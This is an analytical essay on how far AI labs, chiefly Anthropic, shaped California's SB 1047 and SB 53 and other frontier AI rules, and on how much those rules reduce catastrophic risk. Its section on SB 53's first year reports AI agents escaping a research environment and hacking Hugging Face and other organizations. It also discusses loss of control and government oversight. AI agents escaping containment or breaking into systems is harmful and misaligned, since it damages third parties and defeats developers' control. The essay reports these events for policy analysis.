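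An investigator can judge what a lab changed by using process tracing, a method from political science. The investigator lists the possible explanations for a rule, works out what the drafts, dates, votes and testimony should look like if each were true, and checks the record. Some checks can rule out an explanation, since a letter cannot have caused an amendment that came before it. Others can come close to confirming one, as when an unusual figure appears first in a company's request and later in the statute. Most evidence is weaker, and its value depends on how much more likely it would be if the lab had influenced the rule than if it had not. A sponsor's public thanks to a company, for example, prove little, because sponsors like to look reasonable to industry regardless of who suggested the changes.

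People tend to document lobbying when it appears to have influenced policy, so it helps to start with how often lobbying changes policy at all.

### What lobbying usually achieves

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled the issues lobbyists were actually working on rather than picking dramatic cases. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

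Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions 47% of the time, about what chance would produce. Having committee chairs or department-level officials as allies was more useful, though the correlation with success was still below 0.2. One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless, since rich groups often ally with poor ones, opponents mobilize when a proposal looks likely to pass, and existing law may already reflect earlier lobbying.

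Even if lobbying correlates with winning, it may not have changed the outcome. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, came closer to estimating the difference lobbying made. She split the energy bills of the 2007–2008 Congress into 538 separate policies, because Congress often moves a clause from a failing bill into one more likely to pass. Only 45 of these policies became law. Lobbying reports give each company's total spending but not how much went to each policy, so Kang inferred the split from a model in which rival coalitions spend on a policy until another dollar is no longer worth it.

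Kang found that lobbying changed an energy policy's chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points on average. Changing it by 1.2 points would cost one group at least $3 million, even if nobody else lobbied. The spending was still profitable because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, which makes 1.2 points worth over $6 million. At this price, if Anthropic had spent all its federal lobbying money from the second quarter of 2026 on one unopposed policy, it would have changed the policy's chances by about a point at most. The estimate comes from a different industry and leaves out some kinds of influence. In a shorter article about the work, Kang (2015) noted that lobbying may also shape which proposals Congress considers and deter others from reaching the agenda.

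Lobbying can have larger effects in major policy fights. Lobbying by all sides together lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain, according to emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The 13-point drop came from lobbying by whole industries, so a single company's share would be much smaller.

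Companies seem to have more influence over agency rules than over laws. Yackee and Yackee analyzed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. That influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied over 1,500 regulations under review at the White House budget office. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. These associations could partly reflect businesses choosing to lobby where they expected to win. Newer work is less clear. Tran and colleagues cite computational text analyses that found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the content of final rules.

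All this suggests starting with a low estimate, perhaps a few percentage points, for one lab's effect on whether a major law passes, and a higher estimate for its effect on technical details. It also suggests that a lab will find it easier to remove a clause than to get a law adopted. That is a problem for the seat-at-the-table argument, which relies on the lab to help get rules adopted. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* makes a related point about Congress, where AI companies can propose sweeping ideas knowing that they probably won't be adopted. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company was focusing on the states because its chances were better there.

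### Anthropic and SB 1047

Anthropic's influence on California's SB 1047 is unusually easy to trace, because the company put its requests in writing and the letters became public. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt a safety and security protocol, and would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate one before any harm occurred. It had passed the state Senate 32 to 1 by May 2024, according to LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*.

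On July 23 the company's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, set out its terms in Anthropic's 2024 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. It wanted companies to publish a safety protocol but the state to have no say over what was in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would count against the company in court. Anthropic also asked legislators to:

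- abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division;
- drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing companies;
- give companies 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours;
- narrow the protections for whistleblowers and stop covering contractors;
- remove references to perjury and criminal penalties.

The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all its changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" do so.

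In mid-August the committee passed an amended bill that no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had occurred. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* says Anthropic suggested this change. The amendments also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and abolished the Frontier Model Division while moving some of its powers to an existing agency. The cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower protections stayed.

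Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom placed the new version "halfway" between the original bill and the company's own proposal. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried about mandatory audits and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the final text 29–9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

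Anthropic's letter very probably influenced the text. It came three weeks before the amendments, and several of them match it closely. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that Wiener named the company and said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything it requested. But he said he was also responding to "many others in the industry", and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that he had the open-source community in mind. Some of the changes might well have been made without Anthropic.

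People disagree more about how the amendments affected the bill's chances. Opponents did not soften after the amendments, and the votes did not improve, which counts against the argument Anthropic's defenders can make that the amendments made the bill passable. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes within days but still found "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged a veto on August 22. Ghaffary's *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the amended bill. In the Senate, eight more members voted against the bill after the amendments than before.

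The comparison of Senate votes is not quite fair, because the campaign against the bill had grown since May and an unamended version might have done even worse. The Assembly vote may also have been closer than 49–15 suggests. LAist reported the count that afternoon as 41–9, and a bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so the other eight supporters apparently added their votes after passage was assured. The amendments may therefore have saved the bill in the Assembly, but nobody has identified a legislator who says so.

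Critics argue instead that Anthropic weakened the bill and then gave the governor political cover to veto it. They are largely right that it weakened the bill, since the state lost its main means of acting against negligence before people were hurt. Yet even Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that said the change loosened legal liability, thought the bill's basic framework was intact.

The second half can be checked against the veto message. Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Anthropic had supported that focus and in July asked for a way to raise the threshold. If Anthropic's doubts had given Newsom his reasons, he should have objected to the audits or to early court orders instead.

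Some of Newsom's wording does resemble Amodei's August letter, though. Amodei described strategies for reducing risk as being in "rapid evolution" and recommended "very adaptable regulation". Newsom wrote that such strategies were "rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". Both also mentioned the guidance on national security risks expected from the federal AI Safety Institute. Amodei suggested California could use it in carrying out its own law, whereas Newsom cited it as an example of the evidence regulation should wait for. Newsom's staff may have borrowed from the letter, but these phrases were common in 2024, and he used them to support a conclusion Anthropic had not recommended.

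Newsom also hardly needed cover from Anthropic to veto the bill. Its progress had set off an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and prominent Democrats had given him a much better excuse. A firm endorsement from a frontier lab would have made the veto slightly more embarrassing, but Elon Musk's endorsement did not save the bill.

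### From a company's policy to state law

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy from any lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. The EU's Code of Practice took the same approach in July 2025. That September, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that requires all large frontier developers to publish a similar policy.

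At least three other actors have a claim to this chain of influence, which appears to begin with Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, had been developing the idea of such policies and published its own account of them in the same month as Anthropic's. Anthropic credited METR's help, so the company did not invent the idea alone. It added proof that a working lab could adopt such a policy, and experience of where it went wrong. Dempsey wrote in a July 2024 letter that applying the policy to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". OpenAI's version followed within three months, which suggests that another lab would soon have adopted one if Anthropic had not. But OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, in which case it would have taken longer without Anthropic.

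The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. This explains why several companies published at about the same time, and why so many companies with little reason to imitate Anthropic made the Seoul promise. But the request was not wholly independent of the labs. British guidance for the summit recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the one METR and Anthropic were using.

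The last claim belongs to the expert working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended disclosure, and Wiener added the main disclosure duties to SB 53 the following month. A legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, and Anthropic credited the group in its endorsement. But California legislators had considered the idea before the group existed, since SB 1047 would have required published safety protocols. The group probably mattered more for the governor's signature, since Newsom would have found it hard to reject advice he had commissioned.

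The companies' own practices also influenced that advice. Responding to the group's draft, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations reflected what it and other labs already did. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 both as based on the group's recommendations and as a way to "codify" promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. Both explanations can be true, since METR and Anthropic developed the device, the British government spread it, and the working group made it acceptable to a governor who had vetoed a stricter version.

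Anthropic is less responsible for the EU's rules. The AI Act already required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, and the Code had to describe some way of doing so. Without company policies to copy, its drafters would still have written duties for developers, but different ones.

### Comparing the 2024 requests with SB 53

The details of SB 53 are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the bill's general idea is. Wiener wrote both California bills and received a copy of the July 2024 letter, so he knew what the company had asked for.

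| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety policies contain | Mostly, though with mandatory audits | Yes |
| Create no new AI regulator | Dropped the new division but moved some powers elsewhere | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No | Yes, with 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Stop covering contractors in whistleblower rules | No | Yes |
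| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Count a poor safety policy against a company after a catastrophe | Yes | No |

The 15-day deadline is the most telling match, because a general recommendation to disclose more would not produce that specific number. Wiener may still have taken it from someone else who disliked the 72-hour rule. The contractor exemption is weaker evidence, because the committee lists it among changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, and Anthropic supported the bill by then.

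The last row of the table is more surprising. SB 53 leaves out only one of the requests here, liability after a catastrophe, which Dempsey had called "the core of the proposal". Anthropic got its deletions but not its main addition, as one would expect from the research on lobbying. The company may not have fought for liability, which is not among the several improvements it suggested when it endorsed SB 53.

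One of those improvements, which would let regulators update the rules, counts in Anthropic's favor. By September 5, 2025, amendments had removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Anthropic asked for more flexibility three days later, so it probably was not behind that change. Trade groups were still opposing the bill or demanding amendments, and had more reason to want it narrower. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the result in its title.

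### Whether weakening spreads too

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version describes the safeguards the whole industry would need, and relies more on public reports about risk and on outside reviewers. Defenders see this as an honest admission that one company cannot make AI safe alone, and as preparation for laws that bind everyone. Critics reply that Anthropic can learn from reports and reviewers that a model is dangerous, but neither can force the company to stop.

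If other labs copy Anthropic's safeguards, they might also copy its retreat. In that case, they should have loosened their own policies after Anthropic's rewrite, using it as a precedent. But OpenAI loosened its policy earlier, in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That timing fits a common cause, competition, better than imitation of Anthropic. A lab that had not yet weakened its policy could still find it easier to do so after the company best known for caution had done it. Later revisions by Google DeepMind or Meta would be a fairer test.

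A lab that weakens its own safety policy can also weaken what the law requires of it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published policy and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It does not prescribe what the policy must contain. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic argued that without it labs could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law protects disclosure, but a company can lawfully drop a promise to pause as long as it discloses the change. Anthropic had asked for this freedom in July 2024, arguing that companies needed room to learn what works.

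A law of this kind may even encourage companies to promise less, because the state can then punish them for breaking a voluntary pledge. No direct evidence shows that this motivated the rewrite. Anthropic also expected, in its August 2024 letter, that more prescriptive rules could make sense within two or three years, and Amodei's proposals of November 2026 roughly fit that timeline. Legislatures also don't have to copy a weakened template, and according to Amodei, Illinois did not.

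### Putting ranges on the two cases

The ranges below are judgments, because no formula can turn this evidence into a probability. Each starts from the low base rate and is adjusted as far as the records seem to justify. A minus sign means that Anthropic made the rule less likely.

| Rule | Anthropic's action | Compared with | Difference made, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | The two letters of 2024 | Silence | −3 to +5 |
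| SB 1047 becomes law | The two letters of 2024 | Endorsing the bill outright | −7 to 0 |
| SB 53 becomes law | The endorsement of September 2025 | Silence | 0 to +8 |
| California requires published safety policies by the end of 2026 | Everything since 2023 | No Anthropic | +5 to +25 |
| The EU Code requires safety policies in some form | Everything since 2023 | No Anthropic | 0 to +5 |

Anthropic could affect whether SB 1047 became law mainly through Newsom's decision, and the amendments did not address his stated objection. The positive end of the range allows for the possibility that the amendments saved the bill in the Assembly, and the negative end for the possibility that opponents used Anthropic's doubts effectively. Anthropic had a much larger effect on the bill's text. There is perhaps a 30% to 60% chance that, without the July letter, the bill would have kept the attorney general's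 power to sue over negligence before a catastrophe. Removing that power changed no law directly because Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 late, after the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0 and amendments had removed much of what industry disliked. That is a reason to put its share of the credit near zero. But Newsom had vetoed the previous bill after an industry campaign, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter. Its endorsement could have mattered to a governor who was still undecided.

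The range for everything since 2023 is wider because it depends on a longer chain of guesses. METR, the British government, OpenAI and Wiener would probably have produced some disclosure law in California without Anthropic. But they would have had one fewer working example and no frontier lab asking the governor to sign. A figure near the top of the range makes sense for someone who thinks OpenAI published its framework mainly because Anthropic had done so. These estimates cover only the lab's effect on whether a rule exists, and a lab that made a disclosure law more likely could also have made it milder.

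### Two common mistakes

A lab's support for a rule does not show that the lab influenced it, though people often assume it does. Anthropic supported SB 53, which passed, but a company that endorsed only bills likely to pass would have the same record. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same point about regulatory capture, that a rule matching a group's preferences does not establish that the group captured the regulator. Counting only victories can also understate a lab's influence. It would give Anthropic's work on SB 1047 no weight because the bill failed, even though some of the requests Anthropic made then are now in California law.

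The other mistake is to credit several actors with the whole result. METR, Anthropic, the working group and Wiener might each say that SB 53 would not exist without them, and each might be right. Anyone who gives all four full credit has counted one law four times. In the Senate's final vote on SB 1047, the bill needed 21 votes and got 29, so no single supporter changed the outcome, though together they passed it. If it had received exactly 21, every supporter's vote would have been decisive. The differences that individual actors make therefore need not add up to 100%, so they are not shares of a total. A lab deciding whether to endorse a bill should estimate the difference its own endorsement would make, assuming everyone else does what they would have done anyway. A donor comparing METR with Anthropic's policy team can make the same estimate for each, but cannot add the two to get their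 combined effect.

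## Putting a value on the rules obtained

The value of a rule is the share of the risk of an AI catastrophe that it removes, compared with the same world without the rule. Making a rule five percentage points more likely therefore achieves much more if the rule prevents disasters than if companies can comply and carry on as before.

### From a duty to a lower risk

Laws on frontier AI mostly work through information. They require a company to test its models or disclose something about them, and somebody notices a danger as a result. The news then has to reach someone who has the power to stop or change the model and is willing to do so before the harm occurs.

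Suppose a law's duties cover 80% of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Someone notices the danger in half of those cases, a person with power responds in 30% of the cases someone notices, and 40% of the responses come in time. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048, so the law removes just under 5% of the risk. A 10% risk would fall to about 9.5%.

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. In this example, officials respond only 30% of the time, so the law could not remove more than 30% of the risk even if every other link were perfect. Perfect noticing would raise the share of risk removed from 4.8% to 9.6%, while getting officials to respond 80% of the time would raise it to 12.8%. Better testing therefore adds little if the office that receives the results can't act on them.

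A reporting duty adds no value when it produces an alarm that the victim of a hack would have raised anyway. But a rule can help even if no official acts on it. A company that must publish its test results may run the tests more carefully and then decide to delay a release.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier developers. The EU's AI Act applies to every developer of general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones. The thresholds below are numbers of arithmetic operations used in training.

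| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | All such models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a frontier safety policy; report on new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect some whistleblowers | Publish and follow a frontier safety policy; report to a new state office | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
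| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer that signs the voluntary Code of Practice has to write a frontier safety policy and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of its most powerful models.

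A lab with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million in fines in Europe but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is 0.01% of its revenue. Even if the state counted several violations, the fines would hurt such a company mainly through bad publicity.

The RAISE Act hasn't taken effect yet, so it has no track record. For companies that SB 53 already covers, it adds a faster deadline, somewhat higher fines and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office may matter most, because its staff will have the job of reading what the companies send.

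### SB 53's first year

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the policy it wrote under SB 53, shortly before the law took effect. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic argued at the time that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning commitments like these when models improve or competition grows.

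That is true of the compliance framework, but Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document, which it described as "our voluntary safety policy". The pledge to pause that the company dropped in 2026 was in the scaling policy, so the state apparently could not have enforced it. But SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the public some protection against a company that misdescribes what it is doing.

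OpenAI may not have followed its own policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. An outside group could spot this because the documents were supposed to be public, but it could not have checked as easily whether OpenAI ran the tests properly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

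The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, was a harder test. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a research environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

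SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, which the state said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents broke into computers without injuring anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

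Wiener now says that choosing SB 53 over his vetoed SB 1047 was a mistake. SB 1047 might have covered the attack, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But a reporting duty would have helped only after Hugging Face noticed the attack, because OpenAI didn't know about it before then.

California acted, mostly under older laws. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, and the title page of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still become part of the case. Four nonprofits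 also used the unfair-competition law when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Even a subpoena did not get Bonta everything he wanted from OpenAI. He accuses the company of answering with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI has been more forthcoming with the victims, sending notices to 100 outside organizations affected by its models' misbehavior (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

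The state can also learn of a danger from employees, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who gets protection. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks when they go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has less protection. Talking to an outside evaluator is also risky. Duball describes reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the contact for outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and broke its procedures. Either way, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

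Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will not start publishing anonymized summaries until 2027. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law.

### Europe's unused powers

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, fine the developer and restrict the model's sale in the EU. So far, it has used only its power to demand information.

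OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, in which an Anthropic model had also broken into three outside organizations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests under the Act, the office asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to unnamed sources quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not fined either company.

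Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, so some lawyers think the incidents are outside the Commission's authority. The sources Stanciuc cites suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though an agent that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment doesn't fit that phrase very well.

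This matters because a model can be dangerous while a lab is still using it only internally, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If the Commission's powers begin only when a company puts a model on the European market, they may come too late to prevent harm outside the lab during development. And an order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop a lab in San Francisco from running it.

### How large the effect is

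Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' policy advocacy, wrote in September 2025 that SB 53 and the RAISE Act seemed too weak to make more than a trivial difference. But experts Stein-Perlman trusts were more optimistic, so Stein-Perlman concluded that the laws would be "substantially good (for reasons I don't really understand)". Deferring to better-informed people is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the reasoning of unnamed experts.

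*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, is more hopeful. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. The report argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. It also lists what California still has to fix, including the information it gets about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the question, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, but that doesn't weaken the argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar view, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

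None of these people gives a number, and there seems to be no published expert survey or forecast of how much SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU duties reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The ranges below are therefore judgments based on the record so far, and someone else could reasonably pick different ones.

| Link | SB 53 | EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| The duty covers the danger | 30–70% | 30–70% |
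| Someone notices because of the duty | 10–30% | 10–40% |
| Someone with power is willing to act | 10–30% | 20–60% |
| They act in time | 20–50% | 20–50% |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.06–3% | 0.1–8% |

The bottom row exaggerates the uncertainty because it sets every link to its worst or best value at once. The geometric means of the ranges give central guesses of roughly 0.4% for SB 53 and 1% for the EU duties. Both apply to the same labs, so their effects overlap and the total is less than the sum.

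If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, removing 0.4% of it lowers the risk by 0.04 percentage points, which is a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People could disagree about these laws partly because some compare that reduction with the overall risk and find it trivial, while others think about how many people a catastrophe could kill and might find it substantially good.

### A base for stronger laws, or a ceiling on them

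A first law also changes the odds of a second one, and this effect can outweigh the first law's direct benefit. Suppose a stronger law would remove 5% of the risk. If SB 53 makes that law 10 percentage points more likely to pass, the indirect benefit is 0.5% of the risk, more than the central guess for the direct benefit. If SB 53 makes the stronger law 10 points less likely, the loss outweighs the direct benefit, and California would have done slightly better without SB 53.

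Much of the evidence from California suggests that SB 53 is serving as a base for stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On December 7, legislators introduced several AI bills. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Another, SB 27, would limit how much computing power labs can spend on AI research, delay the use of new models for that research, and possibly cap the speed of progress. Attorney General Bonta is promoting "speed limits" of this kind with a state senator, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

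SB 53 deserves only part of the credit for these bills. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier and that events changed this. The summer's hacks would probably have produced new bills even in a state with no AI law. SB 53 contributed a set of definitions to amend, an office that already receives reports, and a well-publicized example of what a narrow reporting duty misses. This may have saved the legislature some months.

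The best evidence of displacement comes from New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Without California's milder law as a model, New York might have kept the stronger text, but Hochul might also have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, leaving the state with no law. Displacement is therefore likely but not certain.

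SB 53 cannot have displaced SB 1047, which had already failed when Wiener introduced SB 53, so SB 1047 is a weaker example than it seems. SB 1047 was stricter and, according to Lawfare, would even have required a way to shut models down.

Preemption could do much more damage than one state copying another, because it stops every state from improving its law. Suppose state laws now remove 0.4% of the risk and have an even chance of being strengthened to remove 5%. Their expected value is 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 5%, or 2.7%. A federal law that removed 1% and overrode the states would more than double today's protection but lose almost two-thirds of the expected value. The conclusion reverses if Congress is at least as likely as the states to strengthen its own law later.

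California Attorney General Rob Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He was also one of 24 attorneys general who opposed an attempt to override state AI laws through a federal agency instead of Congress, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). State attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, but the record of federal AI legislation so far supports their position.

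A federal law that merely copied SB 53 would also add little protection despite its wider reach, because most American frontier labs are based in California or do business there, and SB 53 already applies to them wherever their customers live. If the federal law preempted state laws, it would also stop states from going further than SB 53, which is only a modest first step. ARI quotes even Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

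### Arriving before governments lose control

Even a good rule may be worth nothing if it arrives too late. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should.

Barnett's reference case is an international ban on training runs above a certain size, which governments enforce by tracking AI chips and monitoring large data centers. It could fail if too many chips go untracked, or if developers learn to train large models across many small sites. Better algorithms would also weaken the ban, because they reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For a model that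 takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, the amount would fall to SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. The big labs would remain covered because they also train larger models, but a smaller developer might not be.

Creating a dangerous model is the hardest change to undo. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but a few chips can run it, and the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. A developer that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival country that no copies were left. Governments would then have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, which is far harder.

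Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and Barnett thinks governments may recognize it only after passing it. Barnett therefore wants them to act early and take measures that cost little now. An estimate can account for this by discounting late rules. If there is a 20% chance each year that governments lose the ability to restrain AI, a rule that arrives two years later is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of what it would be worth today. The 20% is illustrative because Barnett gives no probability, but even a much lower figure would make an adequate law in 2027 worth more than an excellent one in 2032.

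The argument for speed doesn't necessarily favor the laws that labs have helped to pass. Barnett treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, together with whistleblower protection, as the minimum. SB 53 and the EU duties cover parts of this, but neither requires companies to report their chip stockpiles. Governments would also need to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to monitor their use. A reporting law helps keep the window open mainly if the reports lead governments to take those further steps.

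Barnett also expects AI companies to gain political power and use it against restraint. That prediction fits the industry's election spending better than it fits Anthropic's support for pacing. But Barnett counts the labs' race to automate AI research among the trends closing the window, and Anthropic is in that race. A lab can therefore help pass a rule while shortening the time in which the rule is useful.

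## Estimating how much a lab speeds up AI development

Acceleration leaves fewer records than policy influence does. A lab's letter to a legislature has a date and a list of requests, but no document shows when OpenAI would have released a model if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's research speeds up the field only to the extent that others would have taken longer to reach the same results. An estimate therefore has to subtract the progress that the lab's staff, chips and capital would have produced elsewhere, known as the replacement effect.

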